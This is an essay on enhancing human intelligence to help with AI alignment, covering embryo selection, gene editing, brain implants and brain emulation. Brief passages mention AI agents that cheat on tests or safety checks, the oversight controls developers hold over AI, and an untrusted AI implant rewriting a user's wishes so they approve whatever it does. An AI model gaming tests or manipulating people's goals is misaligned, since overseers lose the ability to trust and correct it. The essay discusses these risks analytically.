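For years, the figures in the last column were the realistic ones. Gwern's *Embryo selection* estimated that using the best polygenic score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points.

The 0.62 column is based on a newer claim by the American company Nucleus Genomics, which launched a set of models called Vitruvian in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that, by the company's account, its intelligence score accounts for about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings. If genes cause half of the variance, the score captures 38% (19/50) of what an ideal score could, and its accuracy is the square root of 0.38, or about 0.62. The formula then gives a gain of about 7 points for ten embryos,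 the same as the company's own estimate.

### How far to believe the newest scores

The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev had argued that a gain of seven points was out of reach. The scores of the time explained 4.9% of the variance in IQ within families. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in The Infinitesimal, he calculated that even an ideal score built from common variants would explain only 14%, and that selecting the best of ten embryos would then add about 6 points.

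The company's 19% is higher than this limit, but the two figures measure different things. Gusev's limit applies to actual test scores, which are noisy, while Nucleus corrected for the noise to estimate the effect on underlying ability. Nucleus used a short reasoning test from the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Chloe Fawns-Ritchie and Ian Deary found in 2020 that people's scores on two sittings of this test correlate at only about 0.6. Without the correction, 19% becomes roughly 11%, which is within Gusev's limit. Nucleus may therefore be right, but if so, common variants can add little more. Another doubling would have to come from rare variants, which are much harder to study.

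Even with an average gain of seven points, selection would often misjudge individual embryos. Given that siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.45, the higher-scoring of two embryos would grow into the cleverer child only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The American advertising industry's watchdog objected on similar grounds a week before the launch, recommending that Nucleus stop implying that its service can identify which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

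Gusev also describes an unexplained result from a 2022 study of the UK Biobank. The study compared the effects of genetic variants on the people who carry them with the effects linked to the same variants in their parents. For cognitive ability, the correlation between the two was −0.59, as if variants that helped a child did harm when a parent carried them. Gusev suspects that unknown errors in the data produced this result. If he is right, the same errors may distort the scores that companies sell.

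Independent tests on real embryos are rare. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared choosing embryos by polygenic score for breast cancer risk with choosing them by appearance, as clinics normally do. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and the researchers advised against using the scores alone in routine care. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine went further and concluded that nobody should use polygenic screening clinically yet.

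### What parents can buy

Parents can already buy predictions of their embryos' intelligence. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that Nucleus screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and offers predictions about traits including height, eye colour and intelligence. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that its rival Herasight also sells predictions of IQ and longevity.

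Most customers should expect less than seven points. Ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number for one round of IVF, and the first one a doctor implants may not lead to a birth. If it doesn't, the second-best of ten is only 1.0 standard deviations above the average, so the gain drops below five points. The scores also work poorly for people whose ancestors came from outside Europe, because most of the DNA used to develop the scores comes from people of European descent.

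The American market is "dangerously underregulated", according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. British law lets clinics test embryos only for a short list of purposes, mainly to avoid serious inherited disease, and selecting for intelligence isn't one of them.

### Several generations in a dish

The table shows why companies can't reach large gains simply by screening more embryos: going from ten to a thousand only doubles the gain. Repeating the selection would do much more. Shulman proposed this in 2009 under the name iterated embryo selection, and his paper with Bostrom gives four steps:

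1. Test a number of embryos and choose those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough.

Five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would take about two and a half years, and only the last generation would be born. Multiplying the gain from one round by five gives 58 IQ points if the genetic score is perfectly accurate and 36 if its accuracy is 0.62. The true gains would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation and the score becomes less accurate as the embryos grow less like the people geneticists trained it on.

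Inbreeding is another difficulty. If all the embryos descend from one couple, some soon inherit two copies of harmful variants whose effects are normally hidden by a healthy copy. Shulman and Bostrom suggest starting with many donors or using some of the selection to remove harmful variants. They expect the use of many donors to put parents off, because the child would be only distantly related to the people who raised it.

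The main obstacle, according to the reference article *Iterated embryo selection*, is the second step. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi made eggs from the skin cells of mice, and these produced healthy pups that had healthy pups of their own. In June 2026 the Californian company Conception reported the first early human egg cells made this way (*The first early human eggs from stem cells*, 2026). Its scientists turned blood cells into stem cells, then grew them into tiny artificial ovaries with early eggs inside. The eggs are immature, and nobody can fertilise them yet. *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells* (Raj, 2026) quotes the chief executive as saying that a lot of work remains before any clinical trial. When a woman asked him about freezing her eggs, he said it was probably still a good idea.

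Making human sperm outside the body has attracted bolder claims. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) reports that researchers examined those claims and found that scientific and safety problems remain.

### Editing at many sites

Editing would let scientists add the variants they want instead of relying on chance to produce them. The older CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break, which human embryos do badly. When Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried in 2020 to correct a gene for blindness, about half of the repairs failed, and some embryos lost a whole chromosome. Base editing is gentler because it changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands.

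Egli's team tried base editing on human embryos and published the results in *Nature* in September 2026. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that some edits made before the fertilised egg first divided were present in every cell a week later. But the base editor sometimes deleted long stretches of chromosome. It also kept making changes as the embryo grew, leaving different cells with different DNA. Doctors can't predict how such a mosaic embryo would develop, so Egli considers the method unsafe for patients.

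The number of edits is a harder limit on raising intelligence. Egli told Zimmer (2026) of The New York Times that scientists could probably combine three or four edits in one embryo, "maybe even five". If each edit changed both copies of a variant that adds 0.3 IQ points per copy, five edits would add 3 points, less than parents may already get from choosing among ten embryos. Adding 15 points would take 25 such edits, and most variants have smaller effects than the three Rietveld found. If each edit works cleanly 90% of the time, all five edits would succeed in 59% of embryos, all 25 in 7%, and all 100 in almost none.

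Scientists could get round this by editing stem cells in a dish, growing each edited cell into a colony, checking its DNA and keeping only the colonies with the right edits. They could make as many edits as they liked, one after another, with no mosaic embryos. But they would need to turn the final cells into eggs or sperm, so this route also depends on the work that Conception and its competitors are still doing.

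Britain and Australia ban starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, as Monash University's *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development* notes. Since 2015 Congress has barred American regulators from considering a trial. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui started such pregnancies in 2018, to protect the children from HIV, and went to prison for three years. He says that the three children are healthy, but no independent doctor has examined them.

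### Beyond the range of living people

Adding up every favourable variant gives a predicted IQ far above that of anyone who has ever lived. This prediction assumes that the variants' effects add together, as they seem to within the ordinary range. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found a straight-line relationship between people's polygenic scores and their performance on tests and in education, up to scores three standard deviations above average. People with scores that high performed one to two standard deviations better than average.

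Past that point there is hardly anyone to study. IQ points are assigned by rank, so only about one person in 30,000 scores above 160 and one in 3.5 million above 175. A database of half a million people would contain about 16 of the first group and probably none of the second. Nobody can check whether variants that each add a fraction of a point still do so when a person has thousands more of them than usual. The variants might interfere with one another. If scientists shifted thousands of variants in the same direction, side effects on health or temperament would also add up, as would errors that hardly matter when choosing between ordinary siblings.

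Farm animals show that selection can push a trait far beyond its original range. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014), in *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, raised old and new breeds of chicken on the same feed, and the newest weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as the oldest. But breeders raised every generation to adulthood and could stop breeding from birds that turned out badly. Even with that check, modern broilers suffer from weak legs and hearts. Iterated embryo selection saves time by skipping the check, so nobody would know whether five generations of selection had worked until the first children grew up.

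### What AI can and cannot speed up

Most of the AI used in this field is narrow. Axios' *Startup to use AI to assess disease risk in embryos* (2025) describes nine models that Nucleus released under the name Origin to predict diseases in embryos. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts how a change in DNA would affect the activity of nearby genes. It could help with editing, which has to change the variant that affects the trait, while a polygenic score can use one that tends to be inherited along with it.

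Better software can't make up for missing data. A short test taken once is a poor measure of intelligence, and data from a few million people with full genomes and longer tests would probably improve genetic predictions of intelligence more than a better model would. AI could also help Conception's scientists work out which chemical signals turn a stem cell into a mature egg, but the resulting children would still take just as long to grow up.

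Like AlphaFold, a model that scores embryos hardly needs to be aligned. Researchers usually check such a model by comparing its predictions with the test results of adult siblings, but this check stops working for intelligence outside the human range. An agent that ran many rounds of selection by itself would be more worrying, because if it cheated on a safety test, the harm might not show until the child was at school.

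### Yudkowsky and Soares's plan

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they want smarter people. They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that researchers can't yet tell a real solution from one that sounds good. They compare the field to alchemy, whose practitioners were sincerely and repeatedly wrong about turning lead into gold. The alchemists' errors did limited damage and chemists eventually learned better, but an error in aligning a superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

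Many researchers hope to hand the problem to AI instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve it would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They would rather have people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann work on it. Such people might notice when they were fooling themselves and expect an idea to work only when it would. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans can reason this way, though extremely rarely, because Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence.

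Yudkowsky and Soares hold that enhanced people would pose no major alignment problem of their own. They describe humans as "pre-aligned", because a modestly enhanced person would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and other people could largely understand what that person was thinking. They grant that any group trusted to design a superintelligence might try to seize power, but consider this risk manageable if its members are visibly altruistic to begin with, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution.

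The plan starts with a halt to AI, which would need a treaty like the one MIRI drafted. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that enhancement can't run alongside an AI race, because even brilliant researchers would need years or decades and would lose to a company that didn't wait for them. They are very uncertain that enhancement would work and want the world to explore other options too. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It*, adds that smarter people might also write better treaties, and that faster progress in medicine would leave less reason to hurry towards superintelligence. Bostrom's model supports the second point, since a lower death rate means fewer people die during the wait.

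Embryo selection would make exceptional talent much more common, but it would produce hardly anyone beyond the range of people already alive. If the parents of a million children each chose the best of ten embryos, and the children gained seven IQ points on average, about 200 of them would have an IQ above 160, instead of about 30. To reliably produce people more intelligent than John von Neumann, scientists would need iterated selection or dozens of successful edits, and genetic predictions of intelligence become untrustworthy at about that point.

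The other difficulty is that a child conceived in 2027 would not start serious research until around 2050, so the halt would have to last at least that long. Methods that worked on adults would avoid most of this wait. The companion page lists articles on brain implants and on editing brain cells in adults.

### Millidge's reply

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that enhancement would take too long and would replace one alignment problem with a harder one. He considers a much bigger programme, which he calls the biosingularity. It would need five technologies to work cheaply and at scale:

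- eggs and sperm grown from ordinary cells
- artificial wombs
- very cheap and reliable DNA testing of embryos
- genetic studies large and precise enough to guide strong selection
- reliable editing at many sites

He estimates that these are 15 to 30 years away. The children would then need about 20 years to grow up and a few more to achieve anything, so he expects the whole process to take at least 40 to 50 years.

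The number of enhanced children could then grow quickly. At $100,000 per child, roughly the present cost of IVF and surrogacy, a trillion dollars would pay for ten million a year. Millidge takes a trillion dollars as the scale of spending on AI data centres. Society would soon depend on these people, so their values would matter as much as an AI's.

He thinks we already know that humans are not reliably aligned. People want power and status, some clever ones are sociopaths, and power tends to make people worse. We also have far less control over a person than over an AI:

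| | AI system | Enhanced person |
|---|---|---|
| How it learns | Engineers wrote the learning method | Nobody fully understands the brain |
| Thoughts | Developers can read some of them unnoticed | Scanners are crude and the person knows |
| Upbringing | Developers choose the training data | People seek out their own information |
| Testing | Developers can pause, rewind and rerun it | Each life happens once |
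| Correction | Developers can retrain or edit it | Any change is slow, crude and ethically fraught |
| Copies | One success can be duplicated exactly | Every person is different |

An experiment in changing people's character through their genes would also take 20 years and would be wrong to run on children. If some enhanced people turned out to be dangerous, society would have no decent way to stop them before they did harm. Millidge concludes that if we can't align AI, where we have all these advantages, we have no hope of aligning enhanced humans.

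He sees one benefit in the delay, which is that once the first enhanced children were born, everyone would have 10 to 20 years' warning and could watch how they turned out. But he thinks neuroscience good enough to inspect and correct a human mind would probably also be good enough to build a digital one, which would make the enhanced humans unnecessary.

### Are they talking about the same people?

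Much of the dispute arises because Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a small team slightly smarter than the best living scientists, while Millidge imagines a new population of millions with IQs that might reach 300.

Existing people are a fair guide to the effects of a small enhancement. Very clever people have lived throughout history, and they have been neither exceptionally good nor fundamentally different from everyone else. *Charting the cognitive development of children* found almost no meaningful difference in behaviour problems between people with extremely high and extremely low polygenic scores for intelligence. No comparable evidence exists for an IQ of 200 or above, so Millidge is right that people selecting embryos for that level would have no data to guide them. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because "one or two steps beyond Einstein" is already outside the data.

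The number of enhanced people also matters. A project that needs a few hundred researchers can choose them as adults, after teachers, friends and colleagues have observed their behavior for 25 years. No AI system has a record like that. Nobody could screen ten million people a year this way, or keep them out of positions of influence if they were better at nearly every job. The stakes would still be high with a small team, because whoever designs a superintelligence may gain more power than any population of clever people. The institution around the team would therefore have to be extremely good.

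Millidge points out that developers can copy an aligned AI, but if they are mistaken about its alignment, every copy has the same flaw. Enhanced people couldn't copy themselves, and they would differ from one another, so some would probably object to a colleague's attempt to seize power. Developers already have all the controls in Millidge's table, yet their AI agents still cheat. His comparison shows that people are harder to correct than AI, but not that they are as likely to need correcting.

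The deepest disagreement is about where human values come from. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute them largely to the brain that all humans share. Millidge thinks the moral values we care about most come mainly from culture, are learned through language, and often restrain our selfish instincts. He argues that language models can therefore learn them too, and observes that the models already understand morality well. He also argues that human biology alone doesn't keep values stable, since past societies would have been appalled by many of ours.

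He is right about the history, since values have changed enormously in a few centuries while genes have barely changed. But culture works on a brain that is ready to absorb it. *Heritability of personality* (Vukasović and Bratko, 2015) estimates that genetic differences account for about 40% of the variation in personality. Psychopaths grow up in the same culture as everyone else and can usually describe its moral rules, but they care much less about them. Similarly, a language model's grasp of morality shows that it knows the rules, not that it wants to follow them.

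A modestly enhanced child in an ordinary family would have a normal human brain and a normal upbringing, so society could rely on the same laws, friendships and institutions it uses for everyone else. This is less true of a child whose genome is far outside the human range, or of one among millions raised in institutions by the programme that made them. Those children would need to share our values, and nobody knows how to ensure that.

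### Consent, fairness and the history of eugenics

Parents and governments would have to accept these techniques before they could be used on a large scale. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that attitudes to IVF were similar before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval rose sharply afterwards. Approval might rise again if the first child is healthy, but harm to that child could set the field back by decades.

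No child consents to being conceived, but editing adds a risk that the parents chose and that later generations may inherit. Ana Iltis, a bioethicist at Wake Forest University, warned in Zimmer's report that some harm might not be evident until after birth. The case for accepting such risks is strongest when the alternative is a serious disease, but the geneticist Fyodor Urnov points out that parents can usually avoid the disease by choosing an unaffected embryo. A child who would have been healthy anyway has much more to lose if an enhancement goes wrong.

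Some scientists fear that the technology will spread before anyone settles these questions. Nucleus, which sells predictions of intelligence, will help fund the next stage of Egli's research. Urnov says the work gives "baby improvers" a manual. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* argues that excited news coverage made embryo editing look safer and more inevitable than the evidence supports.

The benefits would at first go mostly to people who can afford IVF and whose ancestry matches the genetic databases. A gap of seven points is smaller than the differences that already exist between many siblings, but families could repeat the selection in every generation. Public funding would spread the benefits more fairly, but it would also involve the state in decisions about which children people have, which has a terrible history. In the twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilised more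 than 60,000 people in the name of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who reproduces. Companies answer that they leave the choice to parents. A government running a programme to produce researchers would find that harder to claim.

The people running such a programme would also be planning children's careers before they were born. The children might grow up to prefer music, or resent the planners, and a free society would have to let them do something else. The programme would therefore need many more children than researchers, and the most gifted might not want to do research.

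## Brain implants and brain emulation

Brain implants and brain emulation would enhance adults instead of embryos. A few dozen paralysed people already use implants to move a cursor or speak. Nobody has yet made a convincing emulation of a worm.

### From electrodes to clicks and words

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode has to be within roughly a tenth of a millimetre of a neuron to pick out its spikes, so the most precise devices go inside the brain. The best known is the N1 from Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded in 2016. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the device sits in the skull, and a robot inserts its flexible threads into the brain. The threads carry about a thousand electrodes.

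For cursor control, the threads go into the brain area that directs the hand. The user tries to move a hand towards a target on the screen while a computer records how often nearby neurons fire. Software called a decoder learns which firing patterns go with which directions, then turns new patterns into cursor movements. Users say that after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand.

Decoding speech works similarly, as Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) explains. The electrodes record from areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. The decoder converts the signals first into phonemes, the sounds that make up words, and then into words, which a computer speaks in a copy of the user's voice. Kenneth Shock, who has the muscle-wasting disease ALS, received his implant in January 2026. Engineers calibrated it while he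 said sentences aloud, then mouthed them, and finally only imagined saying them. According to iXBT's *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026), the implant doesn't pick up stray thoughts or memories, because the user has to make a deliberate effort to speak.

AI has made decoders more reliable. Brain signals drift from day to day, so decoders used to need frequent recalibration. In October 2026 Neuralink reported training an AI model on 50,000 hours of brain recordings without labels for what the person was doing. Decoders built on this model kept working for weeks without recalibration.

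Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when American regulators approved its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. This is slower growth than Musk had suggested on the last day of 2025, when he announced, according to Becker's Hospital Review, that "high-volume production" and almost entirely automated surgery would begin in 2026. The hardware has improved. Some of the implant's threads pulled back out of the first patient's brain, but Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that after the company made changes, the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 patients. Neuralink says it has seen no serious adverse events caused by the device.

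### Has anyone exceeded a normal ability?

| Task | Best results with an implant | People without one |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor to targets | 11.32 bits a second | 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse, on average |
| Typing | 40 words a minute | 120 for an advanced typist |
| Speaking | 62 to 78 words a minute | About 160 for a comfortable presentation |

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking the right square on a 1,024-square grid carries 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. The cursor record is therefore equivalent to little more than one correct click a second on that grid.

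That record is the closest anyone has come to beating a normal ability, but the comparison is between the best result from an implant and an average result from a mouse. The figures also depend on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured only about 5 to 6 bits a second for an ordinary mouse, and 0.3 to 0.5 for a headband that needs no surgery.

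The speech results come from two university teams in California that published in 2023, and both systems got about one word in four wrong. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues improved memory by about a third in eight epilepsy patients by stimulating the hippocampus with patterns recorded when they had remembered well. Many people with epilepsy have poor memories, so this too was closer to restoring an ability than to enhancing one. Nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy person think better.

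Healthy people would also need a good reason to accept brain surgery, which can cause bleeding and infection. Several companies hope to avoid such surgery. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company plans to connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes and send information by ultrasound, and that its time frame is "decades rather than years". A rival, Synchron, threads its device through blood vessels. Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million to read the brain by ultrasound without an implant.

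Ultrasound covers far more of the brain than electrodes do. In *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), the company Aleph estimates that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, and presents a detailed image of blood vessels taken through an intact skull. But Aleph's method tracks blood flow, which responds to neural activity over several seconds. The method might show what a person is looking at, but the slow response would make it poorly suited to typing.

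### Ten bits a second

Musk thinks slow typing and speech hold people back. In August 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Neuralink's users might communicate at a megabit (a million bits) a second within five years.

The biologists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that the fingers aren't the problem. They count only the information that changes the outcome of a task. A typist who presses the wrong key changes the text, while one who presses the right key slightly harder doesn't. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. They apply the same method to feats of perception and memory:

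| Task | Calculation | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | 2 words a second × 5 letters × 1 bit | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 18 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 5 |

Inspecting the cube takes little movement, yet the rate is about the same as for typing, so muscles don't seem to set the limit. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times as much as people act on. Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the feeling that our inner life runs much faster than our speech. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, which a telephone could handle. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American, suspects that no amount of neural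 engineering can get around the limit.

Some of their figures are higher, including 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages. Much of the difference comes from whether the estimate accounts for context. *From “um” to “yeah”* (2024) used a language model to measure how predictable each word of a conversation was from the words before it, and found about 13 bits a second. But even 39 bits a second is about 25,000 times slower than a megabit a second.

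One objection is that most of the brain's work is unconscious. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks, according to Case Western Reserve University, but he expects much higher rates for activities like walking. In a comment described in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), he and Andrew Pruszynski argue that unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. If they are right, a person who wants to walk naturally in a robotic suit may need a very fast link, though it would not help anyone think faster.

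Matt Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics, has a commercial interest in high data rates but makes two reasonable points. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate of only a few characters. A device may therefore need many electrodes to extract a few bits. He also thinks that people who have lost their sight want to see again and won't be satisfied with a spoken description of the room. Zheng and Meister had already objected that decades of work on eye implants left every patient legally blind, but the failure of those devices doesn't show that restoring sight is the wrong goal.

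People may also have a faster stream of thought that no existing test can detect, since every test relies on what they later do or say. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) treats this as an open question but expects diminishing returns from adding electrodes anyway. A word that becomes active in the brain may be one of several the speaker is considering, most of which will be rejected. More electrodes would pick up more of these candidates, but the user would still have to choose among them. This limit doesn't rule out other kinds of enhancement, such as a better memory, but those would require engineers to improve the thinking itself.

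### Does merging with AI keep people in control?

Because the link is so slow, a merged person would have to leave most of the work to the AI. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that this has already happened on a small scale. One participant used his implant to give instructions to Grok, an AI agent that then did tasks on his computer. This is valuable for someone who can't type or speak, and gives him roughly the same ability to direct an AI agent that other people already have.

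Musk says the purpose of Neuralink is to let people become "symbiotic with AI", and Altman wrote in 2017 that "the merge" had already begun with phones and search engines. *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 forum essay, makes the full argument for merging. It argues that AGI seems inevitable, that people as they are now will lose control of it, and that alignment probably won't last once the AI is much smarter than they are. It adds that even obedient AI would give bad people more power, and concludes that people must become superintelligent themselves. The essay estimates that this will take about 15 years and that people have about six years of control left, so by its own figures the plan fails unless something slows AI down.

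It also leaves unclear who would be in charge of a merged mind. The human half might set the goals and approve the results. But the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines, and reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. The person would either delay everything or approve things unread, and competition would favor approving them unread, much as it favors agents over tools. The human half might still feel in charge, but whether its wishes counted would depend on the AI's motives, which is the alignment problem.

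One reader of the essay similarly thought that the bottleneck was the speed of human thought, and that after a few weeks or months of rapid AI progress a "cyborg" would be basically an AI system. He also warned against letting an AI that people don't trust write to their brains as well as read from them. Such an AI could change what a person wanted, so that they sincerely approved of whatever it did. Even the simple stimulation from electrodes that treat Parkinson's disease occasionally makes patients manic or impulsive. Merging is therefore safe only if the AI is already aligned, and more reliably than a separate AI would need to be.

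Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter humans, but they also reject the idea that such humans could keep pace with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare the attempt to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to race Ford's Model T. A mechanical horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but engineers will build the racing car long before it. They add that screens already deliver information to the brain very well. To beat reading, an implant would have to store knowledge in the form the brain uses for its beliefs and skills, and nobody knows what that form is. If a person could one day control ten computers by thought, an AI might control a million, ten thousand times faster.

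The comparison assumes a race, so if governments halted AI, an implant that made researchers slightly better would still be worth having. The essay's reader suggested that implants might help with the halt by letting American and Chinese leaders verify that they were telling each other the truth about a treaty. But the implants themselves would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

An ordinary implant raises few of these difficulties. Its decoder needs to be accurate, and the user notices at once when the cursor moves the wrong way. Any AI agent connected to the implant needs as much alignment as it would on a laptop. The patient keeps his own values as long as the device only reads brain signals.

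Security and privacy matter even for simple devices. A hacker who took over a speech implant could say anything in the patient's voice, and the patient might have no other way to contradict it. Better recordings of brain activity could also reveal moods, or words that a person had decided not to say. iXBT reports that the Australian Human Rights Commission looked at 30 companies selling brain devices to consumers and found that 24 could sell their users' data. Neuralink was not among the 30. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and two years later its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's data. Patients also depend on the manufacturer staying in business. When the main eye-implant companies closed, their customers were left with unsupported implants in their eyes.

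### What it takes to copy a brain

Emulation would go much further than an implant, because a computer would do all of the thinking. Developers would need to scan a brain, reconstruct its wiring from the images, and simulate how its neurons behave.

Scanning destroys the brain, because technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, estimates that scanning a mouse brain takes 80 microscope-years, or four years with 20 machines. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning it would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion.

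The memo's cheaper alternative is expansion microscopy, which uses a gel to swell the tissue to 16 to 24 times its original width so that the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Dyes can also show which proteins are present, which electron microscopes mostly can't. The memo estimates that this method would cost about $4 billion for one human brain with faster optics, which exist but don't yet work at the necessary resolution.

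Reconstruction means tracing every neuron from one image to the next. Software does most of this, but people have to correct its mistakes. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. AI helps most by reducing this correction work. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. Software whose output needed no proofreading would cut the total by at least 95%.

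Simulating a brain requires knowing how its neurons and connections behave, as well as how they are wired. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs within a fraction of a second. They know much less about how connections change over hours and days, which is how people learn. Imaging a connection in full detail under a microscope destroys it, so nobody can watch the same one change. An emulation without the rules for these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form lasting memories. If the rules were slightly wrong, the emulation might resemble the original person on a powerful drug.

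| Brain | Neurons | Wiring map | Simulation by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Since 1986 | Crawls, but doesn't learn |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Since 2024 | Some circuits only |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of about 500, in 2025 | No faithful copy |
| Human | 86 billion | Small fragments | No faithful copy |

Researchers have had a complete map of the worm's nervous system for forty years and still have not produced a faithful copy, which is a reason for caution about brain emulation. Past projects also promised too much. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 with about €1 billion over a decade. It absorbed an earlier project, and Schons concedes that several of that project's goals proved harder than expected.

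Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. They identify a shortage of data as the main obstacle, since nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. They think that emulating brains of under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a bee's, is increasingly plausible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute expects that emulating a human brain is still a few decades away.

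### Could human copies amount to a superintelligence?

Carlsmith counts emulations as human because they would inherit human motives by default. A faithful copy of a kind person's brain should include whatever makes that person kind. AI training, by contrast, produces motives that nobody fully chose or understands.

The first emulations would not be very powerful. The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost around $40,000 an hour. It could run at most about five times as fast as a person, because the chips have to exchange results after every small step. One per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations.

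Simpler models could need far less computing power. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second is enough, two or three H100s could run one emulation, and the world's AI chips could run more than ten million. But his estimate is for matching what a brain can do, and a faithful copy of one person may need much more.

Having many copies wouldn't be enough to make them superintelligent, just as Microsoft's staff could not have beaten Lee Sedol at Go in 2000. Running them faster might be. A copy of Lee Sedol with a thousand times as long to think about each move would probably beat the original. At that speed, a team of copied scientists would do nearly three years of thinking every day, and could spend some of it on improving their own minds. They might soon be far better than any living expert at most things. A ban on superintelligence that didn't cover such a team would leave open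 another way of building one.

Research on emulation could also lead to superintelligent AI before anyone finished emulating a person. An emulation requires both the general rules by which neurons learn and the wiring of one particular person's brain, but an AI developer could use the rules alone. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that even a partial understanding of how the brain stores knowledge might inspire AI researchers before biologists could complete their work.

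This risk is small according to the memo, which estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day on average, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress. That average may include a small chance of a very large effect. Discovering the brain's learning rules would be most dangerous in a world that relied on a cap on computation, because the rules could make the cap too loose. That is also the world that would have enough time for emulation, and its governments might have to keep some neuroscience secret.

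### Trusting the copies, and giving them rights

The AI that traces neurons doesn't need to be aligned, because experts can check a sample of its work. AI that worked out the brain's learning rules would be harder to check. Friends could talk to a copy of a person for an afternoon and find nothing wrong, even if a small error in those rules would slowly change its personality over the following year.

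The memo predicts that AGI will arrive before human emulation, which would take at least six months more, and more likely over a year. People who hoped to use emulations to solve alignment would therefore have to keep AGI under control before the first emulation existed. If governments banned AGI instead, the ban might have to last for decades, because emulation would have to be developed with weaker tools. Emulations could also undermine the ban, since fast emulations of AI researchers would be very good at building superintelligence.

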